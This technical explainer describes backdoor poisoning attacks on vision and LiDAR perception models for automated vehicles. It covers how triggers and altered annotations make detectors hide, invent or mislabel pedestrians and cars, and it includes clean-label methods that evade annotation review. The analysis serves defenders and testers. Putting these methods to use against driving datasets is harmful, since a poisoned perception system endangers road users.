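# Backdoor attacks on object detection, segmentation, LiDAR and sensor-fusion models

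## How poisoning changes when a model outputs boxes, masks and 3D objects

A backdoor attack gives a machine-learning model a hidden behaviour during training. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but makes an error the attacker chose when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears. The attacker usually implants this behaviour by poisoning, which means altering some of the model's training examples. Researchers first developed the idea on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. An automated vehicle relies on other kinds of model: camera detectors that draw boxes around road users, segmentation models that label every pixel, detectors that find objects in the 3D points from a LiDAR (a laser scanner), and models that combine several sensors. The form of the attack and the way to measure its success differ for each kind.

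### One label per image

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the classic demonstration on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attackers copied some of the training images, lit one or a few pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the originals are always dark, and changed the label. They then trained a network on both the clean and altered images. Training strengthens features that predict the label, and the bright pixels always predicted the altered label, so the network learned to link the two. In one version, the network was meant to label every triggered digit one higher, and it did so on more than 99% of triggered test images. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained only on clean images. A buyer who checks such a model on a held-out test set without triggers won't detect the backdoor,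 because none of the images activate it.

BadNets also tested the attack on American traffic signs. With each of three stickers as the trigger, the backdoored networks classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a model without the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the trigger can work in a photograph of a real sign, but one photograph can't show how often. The network was a detector, Faster R-CNN, but the attack only changed a sign's class, and the paper scored it as if it were an attack on a classifier. The researchers did not try to make the detector miss a sign or report one that wasn't there.

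### Many outputs per image

A detector returns a list of objects, each with a box, a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. One street image may yield twenty entries that all have to be right, which gives an attacker options that a classifier does not offer. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) set out the goals that later work has largely kept: making the detector report an object that is not there (an appearance attack), miss one that is there (a disappearance attack) or give real objects the wrong class (a misclassification attack). The attacker does this by adding a box to the training annotations, deleting one or changing its class. A backdoored detector may miss only the pedestrian beside the trigger and report every other road user correctly, so its output as a whole still looks normal.

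The same freedom makes the link between trigger and effect harder to teach. In a classifier, the trigger and label both belong to the whole image. Chan and colleagues point out that a detector has to learn how the trigger relates to several objects, and that it consists of several sub-modules, such as one that proposes regions and another that classifies them. Suppose an attacker deletes the box of every pedestrian who stands next to a certain sticker. The untouched images still train the model to box pedestrians, as do the other pedestrians in the altered images. The model therefore has to learn that the sticker removes only the box of the person next to it.

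Changes in a trigger's position and size also make these attacks harder. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *DETOUR* that a trigger activates different features as it moves across the image and passes through different levels of the network as it grows or shrinks. When they trained detectors on a trigger fixed in the top left corner and tested it at 144 positions across the image, the average success rate was only about 4%. An attacker who cannot control where the trigger will appear in the camera's view therefore faces a harder task than the early classifier results suggest.

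A segmentation model does not list objects. It assigns every pixel exactly one class, and the classes include both countable things (cars, people) and uncountable regions called stuff (road, sky, vegetation). *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who repaints a region of the label mask, whereas an attacker on a classifier flips one label per image. As in detection, objects can vanish, appear or change class. A detector can miss a car by drawing no box around it, but a segmentation model must still give its pixels a class. Making the car disappear therefore means labelling it as something else, such as road, and a planner that reads the segmentation map may then treat the spot as drivable. The attacker can also turn one kind of stuff into another, such as pavement into road, an error that has no equivalent in a box detector.

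### LiDAR points and fused sensors

A LiDAR sends out infrared pulses at many angles and times the echoes to build a point cloud, which is a set of 3D positions. Each point usually also has an intensity, which records how strongly the surface returned the light. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, note that this data is hard for a neural network to process because the points are sparse, unordered and not arranged on a grid. A 3D box needs a centre, three dimensions and a heading, and the detector must often infer all seven numbers from a handful of points. Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, note that pedestrians and cyclists return far fewer points than cars, and that the number of points on any object changes sharply with distance. A trigger made of points also loses points as the object carrying it gets farther away.

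Most LiDAR detectors first divide the scene into a grid. *PointPillars* (2018) divides the ground plane into cells and treats everything above a cell as one column, or pillar. As *AFDet* (2020) describes the process, the detector assigns each point to a pillar by its position on the ground, passes each pillar's points through a small learned layer, keeps the maximum of each feature, and puts the resulting summary back at the pillar's place in the grid. An ordinary 2D image network then processes this "pseudo-image" seen from above, and a last stage predicts the 3D boxes. A voxel detector such as SECOND also divides the space vertically, into small blocks, and runs 3D filters over the blocks that contain points. Some detectors skip the grid and work on the points directly. The grid matters to an attacker because it discards data. *PointPillars Backbone Type Selection For Fast and Accurate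 LiDAR Object Detection* (2022) mentions caps on both the number of pillars and the number of points in each, so part of a trigger may be lost before it reaches the network. But the maximum keeps only the strongest response for each feature, so a few unusual points can in principle determine the summary of a whole pillar.

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors to produce one set of detections. A camera records colour and texture but does not measure distance directly, while a LiDAR measures distance but records little of what is painted or printed on a surface. Kim and Kaur place fusion early in the vehicle's processing chain, before the perception models whose results feed decisions, route planning and finally steering and braking. Other designs merge the two streams inside the network or compare finished detections at the end. In all of these designs, the system must match camera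 pixels with LiDAR points from the same object. Data from a second sensor can counteract an error in the first, but only if the model has learned to give that data enough weight, and in a poisoned model the attacker has influenced that learning.

### Overlap, average precision and clean mAP

Judging whether a detection is correct requires a rule for matching predicted boxes to real objects. The usual rule is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two 10 by 10 boxes are offset by 5 units along one side, they share an area of 5 × 10 = 50 and together cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150. Their IoU is 50/150, or about 0.33, which is below the common threshold of 0.5. The offset can be at most about 3.3 units to meet that threshold, or about 1.8 units to meet a threshold of 0.7. For 3D boxes, volumes replace areas. Parsons and Li use thresholds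 of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists when they match LiDAR detections.

Average precision (AP) builds on this match. For one class, the evaluator ranks all detections by confidence and goes down the list, computing precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far) at each step. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose a scene holds two cars and the detector returns three boxes: a correct one at confidence 0.9, a false one at 0.8 and another correct one at 0.7. Precision is 1 after the detector finds the first car and 2/3 after it finds the second, so AP is about 0.83 (half of 1 plus half of 2/3; benchmarks differ slightly in how they draw the curve). Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Chan and colleagues compute it at an IoU of 0.5. Others average it over thresholds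 from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives much lower figures for the same model.

Clean mAP is the score on test data without triggers. Attack papers report it to show that the poisoned model would pass an ordinary acceptance test, since a large drop from an unpoisoned model's score would reveal the attack. As in the digit experiment, an unchanged clean mAP is no evidence of safety, because the test data contains no triggers.

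Even on triggered images, a successful attack can leave mAP almost unchanged, because mAP averages over classes. In one disappearance test on COCO, a dataset with 80 classes of everyday object, Chan and colleagues targeted people, using Faster R-CNN as the detector. AP for people fell from 56.8% on clean images to 11.2% on triggered ones, while mAP over all classes fell only from 36.9% to 36.1%. Anyone testing a vehicle's detector should therefore check each safety-critical class separately. mAP can also fall when the targeted object is still detected. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) found that models poisoned by an earlier disappearance attack often produced duplicate or phantom boxes, which lower the score.

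### Why attack success rates do not compare

Nearly every attack paper reports the attack success rate (ASR) as its main result. For a classifier, ASR is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to detection and segmentation as the share of triggered inputs on which the intended misbehaviour occurs. Under this definition, researchers must still decide what counts as an input and what counts as the misbehaviour. Their choices differ widely between *CIS-BA* (2025), an attack on camera detectors tested on video, and *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (2023).

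| Work | What the ASR counts | What makes a case a success |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, disappearance | Boxes of the target class | Confidence falls from above 0.5 to below it |
| Dunnett and colleagues, misclassification | Objects that carry the trigger | The detector reports the target class at an IoU of 0.5 |
| *CIS-BA*, disappearance | Video frames with the trigger | The detector misses the person |
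| *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* | Pixels of the victim class | The pixel receives the target class |
| Parsons and Li, misclassification | Pedestrians and cyclists that carry the trigger | The detector misses the original object and reports a car within 3 m of the trigger |

A backdoor's measured success rate can depend on whether it is calculated over pixels or objects. If a scene contains a truck that covers 19,000 pixels and a pedestrian who covers 1,000, a backdoor that erases only the truck scores 95% by pixels and 50% by objects.

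The usual attack success rate (ASR) for misclassification counts an attack as successful even if the detector returns two boxes for the same object, one with the attacker's class and one with the true class. When Dunnett and colleagues reran the misclassification attack from *BadDet* on COCO with the FCOS detector, the ASR was above 99%, yet the model still reported the true class for 76% of the triggered objects. The ASR doesn't measure how a vehicle would respond to two contradictory boxes, which depends on the software behind the detector.

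An ASR should be compared with a baseline, since any detector misses some objects and a sticker can cover part of one. Chan and colleagues tested their disappearance triggers on unpoisoned models and found rates below 5%, so the poisoning accounts for most of their effect. Poisoning rates, the share of training samples that the attacker has altered, are ambiguous about units in the same way. If a dataset has 1,000 images with ten objects each, and the attacker alters one object in each of 100 images, the rate is 10% by images and 1% by objects. Dunnett and colleagues found both conventions in the work they compared.

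### Three questions for every case

The success rates are not directly comparable, so it helps to ask of every attack whether the attacker can edit the annotations, whether the attacker can control training, and whether anyone tested the trigger with real sensors.

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes both the sensor data and the annotations, while in a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the sensor data and every annotation stays correct. Parsons and Li consider the dirty-label attacker unrealistic for much of the industry, because companies that label their own recordings keep tight control of the labels, and pipelines that use purchased labels have review stages to catch errors such as a pedestrian marked as a car. An outsider might still manage to place an object in the scenes that a company's vehicles record. Their argument is good for in-house data but weaker for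 a dataset downloaded from a stranger, who may have written the annotations too. Chan and colleagues assume this second case. A clean-label attack is harder because the labels don't contain the false association, so the model has to learn the trigger as part of what the target class looks like. Parsons and Li designed their trigger on a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker trains when the victim's own model is out of reach.

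An attacker who controls training can do more than one who controls only the data. In *BadNets* the attacker trains the model and may change anything, as long as the finished network passes the customer's accuracy check. Chan and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, assume an attacker who can poison data and labels but leaves training to the victim. Dunnett and colleagues again assume a malicious trainer, who adds a term to the training objective that penalises the model for recognising a triggered object. They justify this with their finding that poisoned data alone often failed to implant a reliable backdoor in a detector, even at very high poisoning rates. A defender may discover poisoned data by inspecting the dataset, but this offers no protection against a malicious supplier who delivers only trained weights.

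Most experiments insert the trigger into stored images or point clouds, so they don't test it under the glare, blur, odd angles and distances that real sensors encounter. Dunnett and colleagues tested both digital and physical triggers on traffic signs. With FCOS, their disappearance attack succeeded on 94% of signs when the trigger was inserted digitally and on 60% when it was photographed on physical signs. The two sets of signs also differ in other ways, so the camera may not explain the whole gap, but testers should expect physical triggers to work less well. Parsons and Li inserted their trigger into recorded LiDAR scans and leave open whether it would work as a physical object.

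## BadDet: making objects appear, change class or disappear

The attacker in *BadDet* posts a dataset with altered images and annotations online and waits for someone to train a detector on it. Chan and colleagues expect the attack to carry over to real scenes, although they tested it only by inserting patterns into stored photographs. *TransCAB* (2022) describes three earlier detector backdoors, including a T-shirt that hid its wearer, but in each the attacker also trained the model. *BadDet* showed that an attacker could succeed by poisoning the data alone. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on a defence, still uses *BadDet*'s division of attacks by goal.

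### Four edits to the training data

*BadDet* describes an appearance attack, a disappearance attack and two misclassification attacks, one for single objects and one for whole scenes. In every case, the attacker overlays a small chessboard pattern on some training images and edits their annotations to match the intended error.

| Attack | Where the trigger goes | What the attacker does to the annotations | Share of images poisoned |
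|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A random place in the image | Adds a box of the target class around the trigger and keeps all real boxes | 10% |
| Regional misclassification | The top left corner of every object outside the target class | Changes the class of these objects to the target class and leaves their boxes in place | 30% |
| Global misclassification | The top left corner of the image, once | Changes the class of every object to the target class and leaves the boxes in place | 30% |
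| Disappearance | The top left corner of every object in the target class | Deletes the boxes of these objects and keeps all others | 20% |

The target class in the main experiments was always "person", so the appearance attack made the detector report people who weren't there, the misclassification attacks made it label other objects as people, and the disappearance attack hid people from it. In the regional attack, each trigger affects the object that carries it. The global attack is more demanding, because one pattern in the corner of the picture has to change the class of every object, even those on the far side. Chan and colleagues imagine such a pattern beside a highway, where a car that suddenly registers all the traffic around it as pedestrians might brake hard and cause a crash.

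### Results on two detectors

Chan and colleagues trained two detectors on images from COCO and from PASCAL VOC, an older collection of photographs with 20 classes. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies them, while YOLOv3 predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. Each cell below gives the ASR, with clean mAP in brackets, both in percent.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
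|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 98.1 (69.6) | 95.4 (38.6) | 98.3 (78.7) | 95.8 (54.1) |
| Regional misclassification | 88.2 (67.2) | 62.8 (36.1) | 75.7 (74.8) | 59.4 (53.4) |
| Global misclassification | 61.5 (66.4) | 47.4 (35.3) | 75.7 (73.2) | 48.5 (52.4) |
| Disappearance | 67.3 (76.7) | 80.0 (36.9) | 55.3 (78.2) | 57.4 (53.9) |

The disappearance attack used a larger VOC training set than the other three attacks, which probably explains why Faster R-CNN has a higher clean mAP in the last row.

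Making objects appear was the easiest attack because the detector only has to learn to treat the pattern as a person, whatever surrounds it. It reported the phantom people with an average confidence above 0.95, so software that discards low-confidence detections would keep them.

The other attacks have to overcome the features of a real object. Chan and colleagues attribute the lower success rates for regional misclassification on COCO to its many small objects, which the detector misses even with a trigger on them. These misses count as failures in the ASR. In the global attack, the trigger is also far from most of the objects it should affect. The disappearance attack worked by lowering the detectors' confidence. The boxes that vanished had an average confidence below 0.22, compared with above 0.75 for detected people without a trigger.

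The disappearance attack also needs many examples of the target class. When Chan and colleagues targeted sheep instead of people, poisoning 1% of the VOC images, the ASR was 37%, compared with 67% for people. The other three attacks worked as well with sheep as with people. Road datasets contain many cars and pedestrians, so an attacker who wants to hide those classes would have enough examples.

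Moving the trigger made little difference in this study. The disappearance attack reached 68% with the pattern at a random place inside each person's box. The pattern always stayed on the object. Chan and colleagues varied its position in training as well as in testing, so the result doesn't cover a trigger that appeared in only one place during training.

Some of the poisoned models were easier to spot than others. Chan and colleagues report that clean performance fell by less than 10%, which is a loose limit. On VOC, YOLOv3 had a clean mAP of 78.7% after the appearance attack and 73.2% after the global attack. If an unpoisoned YOLOv3 scores at least 78.7%, the global attack lowered clean mAP by at least 5.5 points, which a buyer with a reliable reference score could notice.

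### What clean fine-tuning removed

Developers often download a detector trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset of their own. To test whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, Chan and colleagues trained both detectors on poisoned COCO data and fine-tuned them on clean VOC data. They conclude that fine-tuning can't remove the backdoor, but their results support this for only two of the four attacks. The appearance attack still succeeded in 92% to 94% of cases and the disappearance attack in 51% to 63%. Success rates fell from around 60% on COCO to about 18% for regional misclassification, and from just under 50% to about 14% for global misclassification. The test images also changed from COCO to VOC, so fine-tuning may not account for all of these drops.

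The researchers attribute the difference to what each attack makes the model learn. An appearance backdoor depends only on the pattern. A disappearance backdoor also depends on how a person looks, which is much the same in both datasets. Misclassification involves all the other classes, some of which the two datasets define differently. The "tv" class in VOC includes computers and monitors, while COCO has a separate class for laptops. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the model label only 5% of "tv" objects as people, but still 38% of cars. Cars look alike in most road datasets, so the average of 18% may understate the risk for vehicle software.

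### Attacks that followed

Later researchers extended these attacks. According to Dunnett and colleagues, a 2023 attack widened disappearance from one chosen class to any object. Liu and colleagues describe AnywhereDoor, in which a single trigger anywhere in the image can make objects disappear or be misclassified. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) mentions Detector Collapse, in which one backdoor makes objects appear, vanish and change class across the whole scene.

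*Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024) replaced the visible patch with faint changes to the pixels. The attacker controls training and optimises the trigger together with the model. On VOC, the ASR was 98–99.9% for disappearance and 87–95% for appearance. Disappearance was the harder of the two in *BadDet*, where the attacker could only edit the dataset and used a fixed pattern, but these results show that it is not harder in every setting.

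### How a missing box trains a detector

In a disappearance attack, the attacker removes boxes from the dataset's annotations. A missing box still affects what the detector learns, because training software treats everything outside the boxes as background, on the assumption that the annotators boxed every object. If a photograph shows a pedestrian and the annotation file has no box there, training penalises the detector for reporting the pedestrian.

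*Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) gives the relevant formula for YOLO detectors. These detectors divide the image into a grid and consider several candidate boxes in each cell. Each candidate has a confidence score C, which training moves towards a target Ĉ. The target is the overlap (IoU) between the candidate and the annotated object it matches, or 0 if it matches none. Training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss. The background part of the loss is the sum of λ(C − Ĉ)² over all unmatched candidates, where λ is a fixed weight.

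Suppose a candidate box covers a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9 and has an overlap of 0.8 with the annotation. Its squared error is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. If the attacker deletes the annotation, the target confidence drops from 0.8 to 0 and the squared error rises to 0.81. Even with λ at 0.5, the box now adds 0.405 to the loss, about 40 times as much as before, so training lowers its confidence.

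Most pedestrians in the dataset still have their boxes, and training on them raises the detector's confidence. The trigger is the only consistent difference between pedestrians with and without boxes, so the detector can reduce its loss on both groups by lowering its confidence where the trigger appears. Faster R-CNN learns in a similar way. Its first stage also trains on background regions, and a region that it scores as background never reaches the classifier. Dunnett and colleagues therefore treat disappearance as a misclassification attack with "background" as the target class.

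Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute in *BadFusion* that deleting boxes works. They attack 3D detectors that combine a camera with a LiDAR, and argue that a deleted box is no longer in the labels and so plays no part in the optimisation. They instead moved the boxes of triggered cars to a different position.

Chaturvedi and colleagues are right that a missing box adds nothing to the part of the loss that trains box position and size, because that part uses only annotated objects. But a detector that also trains on background is penalised for detecting an object whose box was deleted. This should include their own models, which used focal loss for classification. Focal loss was designed for detectors in which background candidates vastly outnumber objects, and it concentrates training on confident mistakes. In its usual form, a background candidate that the model scores as an object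 with probability p contributes −p² ln(1 − p), apart from a constant factor. An ordinary patch of road with p = 0.01 contributes about 0.000001. A clearly visible car without its box, at p = 0.9, contributes about 1.87, nearly two million times as much. Deleting the box would have no effect only if the training software ignored that region, as developers sometimes arrange for areas where the annotation is doubtful.

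Moving a box far enough also leaves the car's true position without an annotation, so relocation may work partly because of the same penalty. The two versions of relocation reached ASRs of 90% and 95%. Chaturvedi and colleagues list no deletion result alongside these, so the experiment can't show that relocation works better than deletion.

The measurements do support a weaker form of the objection. Deleting boxes clearly affected the detectors in *BadDet*, since the ASR was between 55% and 80% on poisoned models and below 5% on unpoisoned ones. But when Dunnett and colleagues deleted the boxes of triggered COCO objects of any class, the ASR was 97% on the DINO detector, 40% on Faster R-CNN and 35% on FCOS. They used smaller triggers than Chan and colleagues, which may partly explain why the ASR on Faster R-CNN was lower than in *BadDet*. Deleting boxes makes all of these detectors more likely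 to miss triggered objects, but on some of them the effect is too weak for an attacker to rely on.

Shin points out that such failures can occur because objects in photographs often overlap. If the attacker deletes one pedestrian's box but keeps an overlapping neighbour's, part of the trigger may lie inside the remaining box, which still trains the detector to report a person. The detector is then trained to respond to the same pattern in opposite ways. This conflict would be common in crowded street scenes, so an attack that works on photographs of single people may work less well there.

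### Why mAP hides a missing class

When a detector misses every object in a class, the drop in mAP depends on the number of classes. Suppose a detector handles 20 classes, as in VOC, and its average precision for people is 76%. If a trigger makes it miss every person, that figure falls to 0, but mAP falls by only 76/20 = 3.8 points because it averages over all 20 classes. A different camera or a cloudy day could cause a drop of that size.

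Chan and colleagues observed this on VOC. With the trigger on every person, the average precision of Faster R-CNN for people fell from 76.6% to 27.1%. A drop of 49.5 points in one of VOC's 20 classes should lower mAP by about 2.5 points, and the measured fall was 2.2, from 76.7% to 74.5%. On COCO, which has 80 classes, losing a class completely can lower mAP by at most 1.25 points. The loss would be much easier to see in the mAP of a road detector with only three classes, such as cars, pedestrians and cyclists, where losing a class with an average precision of 76% would lower mAP by about 25 points.

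mAP also depends on which annotations are used for scoring. Chan and colleagues scored the same triggered images against the attacker's version of the labels, in which the people have no boxes. The mAP was then 76.7%, the same as the clean score, because detecting nobody was correct under those labels. This score measures whether the attack did what the attacker intended. A safety tester needs the score against the true annotations, and a reader of an attack paper has to check which of the two a table contains.

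### Attacking by Aligning: poisoning without false labels

An attacker who edits labels leaves evidence in the annotation files. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by using labels that are already correct. Every annotated photograph has a large area outside the boxes that counts as labelled background, and a detector trains on it as the YOLO formula describes.

For a disappearance attack, the attacker pastes copies of the trigger onto the background of training images, away from every annotated object. The annotations remain correct because the trigger isn't an object and has no box. During training, the detector learns to give low confidence to regions that contain the trigger, and no training image shows the trigger on an object to correct this. At test time, the attacker places the trigger on an object, which lowers the detector's confidence there too. In heat maps of poisoned detectors'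 internal scores, the scores that mark a region as an object dropped where the trigger covered part of one. The attack has no target class, so the same trigger can hide a person, a car or a dog.

For an appearance attack, the attacker places the trigger on real objects of the target class, whose boxes and labels are correct. The detector learns to associate the trigger with that class. When the trigger appears on an empty road, the detector predicts a box of that class around it.

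Cheng and colleagues tested both attacks on COCO with a small patch of random noise as the trigger. For disappearance, they counted only objects that the model had found without the trigger and that were at least five times as wide and as tall as the patch. This makes it unlikely that objects disappeared simply because the patch covered them. The appearance attacks all poisoned 0.16% of the images.

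| Detector | Share of images poisoned for disappearance | Disappearance ASR | Appearance ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 96.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 94.2% |

On unpoisoned models, the patch made 1.6% to 6.6% of objects disappear and almost never made a nonexistent one appear. Clean mAP fell by less than one point in every case.

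BadDet's headline result is an ASR of 92.6% for the disappearance attack with 5% of the images poisoned. This figure almost certainly describes only YOLOv3, because the result at 10% in the same series of tests is identical to the YOLOv3 result in the table. Poisoning 5% of COCO means altering about 5,900 of its roughly 118,000 training images. At 1%, or roughly 1,200 images, the ASR was 43.9%. The figures for Faster R-CNN and DETR required a trigger in every training image, and DETR, a transformer-based detector, still found about half of the triggered objects. An attacker who contributes a small part of a dataset could not reproduce those two results.

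The appearance attack seems to need far less poisoning, but the 0.16% figure depends on the choice of target. Cheng and colleagues put the trigger on every hair dryer in COCO, and only about 190 images contain one. They got similar results with toasters and scissors. A phantom pedestrian is a more worrying error for a vehicle, but people appear in a large share of COCO images, so an attacker who marked every person would have to alter a large part of the dataset. Marking only some people might also work, though they did not test this for any common class.

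Both backdoors survived fine-tuning on 21,000 clean images. The appearance attack's success rate stayed close to 100%, and the disappearance attack's stayed above 90%. The researchers also tested their COCO-trained model on BDD100K, a driving dataset, and measured success rates of 97.5% for disappearance and 91.2% for appearance. They again inserted the trigger digitally, so the result shows that the backdoor works in street scenes but not whether a printed pattern would activate it.

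Cheng and colleagues used one fixed trigger size in training and testing, which is a weakness because a sticker on a real car looks larger as the camera approaches. Dunnett and colleagues repeated the disappearance attack on three detectors. The ASR was between 51% and 62% with the original fixed size, and fell to between 32% and 38% when they scaled the trigger to the object. These results may understate how well the original attack works, because Dunnett and colleagues propose a rival attack and left out the YOLO models on which the original had done best. But their test is more realistic for vehicles, which encounter objects at all distances.

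In *Attacking by Aligning*, the attacker decides only where to place a fixed pattern. This requires no surrogate model and very little knowledge of the victim's detector. Parsons and Li describe the method as matching the internal features of poisoned images to those of a target class, but the published method optimises no features.

### What annotation review would catch

A reviewer who draws the annotated boxes over the images has a good chance of finding three of the four attacks in *BadDet*. The appearance attack adds a box labelled "person" around a patch with no person in it. Regional misclassification leaves correct boxes with obviously wrong labels, such as "person" on a bus. Global misclassification is the most conspicuous because it labels every object in an affected image "person". The poisoning rates are also high enough for spot checks to work. If 10% of the images contain a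 false "person" box, a random sample of 100 will include about ten of them, with less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of including none.

Disappearance is harder to spot because reviewers tend to check the boxes that are there. Honest annotators also miss people, especially small or half-hidden ones, so one missing box doesn't prove poisoning. The reviewer has to look for objects without boxes and then check whether they share anything, such as a patch in the corner. A detector trained on trusted data can help by listing confident detections that have no matching annotation. In *BadDet* the attacker deleted the box of every person in a poisoned image, so a picture with several clearly visible people and no "person" label is a strong sign of poisoning.

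None of these checks would find the poisoning in *Attacking by Aligning*, because every label is correct and the evidence is in the pixels. Several identical patches of noise on the background of one photograph look odd, but someone checking labels has no reason to reject the image. Most people would ignore a copyright mark, which worked almost as well as noise in the disappearance tests. A useful review would search the dataset for small patterns that recur across unrelated images, then compare where they occur. A mark that appears only outside the boxes, or on every object of one class, deserves a closer look even if it seems harmless.

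Cheng and colleagues present their attack as the first clean-label backdoor for detectors, but *TransCAB* had already found another way past annotation review. Its poisoned images match their annotations at full size, but once the training software shrinks them, they show a person in the trigger T-shirt with no box. Cheng and colleagues can still claim to be first if the labels have to be correct both before and after resizing. *TransCAB*'s attack hid people in more than 90% of real-world test scenes, with a real T-shirt as the trigger and only 0.14% of the training images poisoned. At that rate, a random sample of 100 images has about a 13% chance of including a poisoned one, and a reviewer would recognise it only by viewing it at the resolution the detector receives.

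## DETOUR and BadDet+: real objects as triggers for camera detectors

The T-shirt trigger in *TransCAB* worked in front of a real camera, but Chan and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues and Shin inserted their triggers into stored photographs. An inserted pattern keeps the same colours and, in most experiments, the same shape and orientation, while a real object's apparent size, angle and colour change as a car drives past it. Three recent attacks try to handle these changes, but they differ widely in what the attacker controls, and one has no physical test.

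| Attack | Detectors | Trigger | What the attacker controls | Share of images poisoned | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETOUR, Liu and colleagues | DETR | Photographs of a mug | Data, labels and training, but with the ordinary loss | 30% for misclassification, 70% for disappearance | None |
| BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues | FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DINO, YOLOv5 | A blue square | Data, labels and the training loss | 50% | Photographs of traffic signs, number not reported |
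| *CIS-BA* | YOLOv3, YOLOv8 | A person under an umbrella | Labels only | 1.5% | Nine videos, about 17,000 frames |

An attacker who supplies only data or annotations could carry out only the last of these attacks as published. DETOUR requires the attacker to train the model. BadDet+ also requires the attacker to rewrite the loss, which is a much stronger assumption.

### Why a fixed position teaches a brittle link

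If the trigger always appears in the same corner at the same size, its position and size predict the altered labels just as well as its pattern does. No training example shows the pattern anywhere else, so training doesn't teach the network to ignore the trigger's position. A detector also has to report where objects are, so the network contains position information that the backdoor can use.

The corner patch that Liu and colleagues moved across the image shows this dependence. It was meant to make DETR label every object as a person. Its success rate averaged about 4% across the 144 positions, the same as if the backdoor had worked at only six of them. Within 80 pixels of the trained corner, the average was between 13% and 51%, increasing with patch size.

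The attack's success also depended on the patch's size. After training with a patch 50 pixels wide, tests in the trained corner succeeded in 87% of cases at that size, about 70% at twice the size and fewer than 10% at a fifth of the size. A sticker too far from the camera could therefore fail even in the right part of the image. Alternating the patch between two positions in training raised the average success rate across the image from 6% to between 17% and 47%, but the backdoor still worked mainly near those two positions.

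These tests tied the patch to a corner of the image. In *BadDet* the patch sat at the corner of each object's box, so it moved around the image with the objects. That should weaken the dependence on image position, but the patch still has a fixed place relative to the object, and a sticker on a pedestrian's back would be in a different place. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Dunnett and colleagues trained a detector with the patch at one point of the box and tested it at another, so their results don't show how much the attack depends on the patch's position within the box.

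### DETOUR: a mug at many sizes and angles

For DETOUR, Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from many directions. The attacker pastes these views into training images at varying sizes and positions, and changes the annotations to suit the attack's goal. Because the mug's size, position and angle vary, they don't predict the altered labels, so the network has to rely on what the mug looks like.

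The attacker is a model supplier who draws new trigger sizes and positions for every pass through the data. An attacker who only publishes a dataset can't change the images between passes, but could include many variations from the start. The attack uses the ordinary training loss, so it might also work for this weaker attacker, though the researchers did not test this.

The table compares DETOUR with a patch that stayed in the top left corner during training. Each figure is a percentage for a trigger 50 pixels wide in a 640-pixel image. An unpoisoned model had a clean mAP of 72.2% at an IoU of 0.5.

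| Goal | Clean mAP with DETOUR | Fixed patch, trained corner | Fixed patch, average over positions | DETOUR, same corner | DETOUR, average over positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects become people | 70.2 | 85.2 | 4.5 | 84.7 | 82.6 |
| One class disappears | 71.7 | 99.6 | 9.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| New objects of a chosen class appear | 72.2 | 100 | 27.4 | 100 | 99.6 |

The fixed patch and DETOUR work equally well in the trained corner, but across the whole image the fixed patch mostly fails, while DETOUR works almost as well as it does in the corner. A test limited to that corner would have missed this difference. At 70 pixels, DETOUR's averages for the same goals were between 78% and 99%. Clean mAP stayed within about two points of the unpoisoned model's for these goals, but fell to 64.4% when the attack aimed to make objects of random classes appear.

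Varying the trigger in training clearly makes a backdoor less dependent on position. How well it would work in front of a camera is still unknown, because the researchers pasted the mug into every test image. They reported no physical attack success rate (ASR) and no physical samples. A pasted mug casts no shadow, has no motion blur and is never partly hidden by another object. The test views also appear to come from the same set of photographs as the training views. If so, the results don't cover new angles or lighting.

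The size of the trigger matters for vehicles too. With a 60-degree lens, a mug 10 cm wide spans 50 pixels of a 640-pixel-wide image only when it is about 1.1 m from the camera, so a trigger for road use would have to be much larger. Liu and colleagues say that any object could replace the mug, but they tested only the mug.

Two further details make the figures less certain. For misclassification, the paper's formula counts an image as a success if even one object is labelled as the attacker's class, so a street scene with one mislabelled object out of ten would count. Another passage instead describes the rate as a share of objects. The paper also gives COCO, which has 118,000 training images, as the dataset, but it reports 50 passes through the training data in about 3,870 seconds on one graphics card. With all of COCO, that would be roughly 1,500 images per second, which is far too fast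 for DETR, so at least part of the work seems to have used a smaller dataset.

One side result helps explain why the researchers chose a clearly visible object as the trigger. When they blended a faint patch into the images instead, the detector could not pick it out and began to label ordinary objects as people. The poisoned model labeled only 40–60% of clean objects correctly, compared with more than 90% for an unpoisoned one, so an ordinary acceptance test would expose it.

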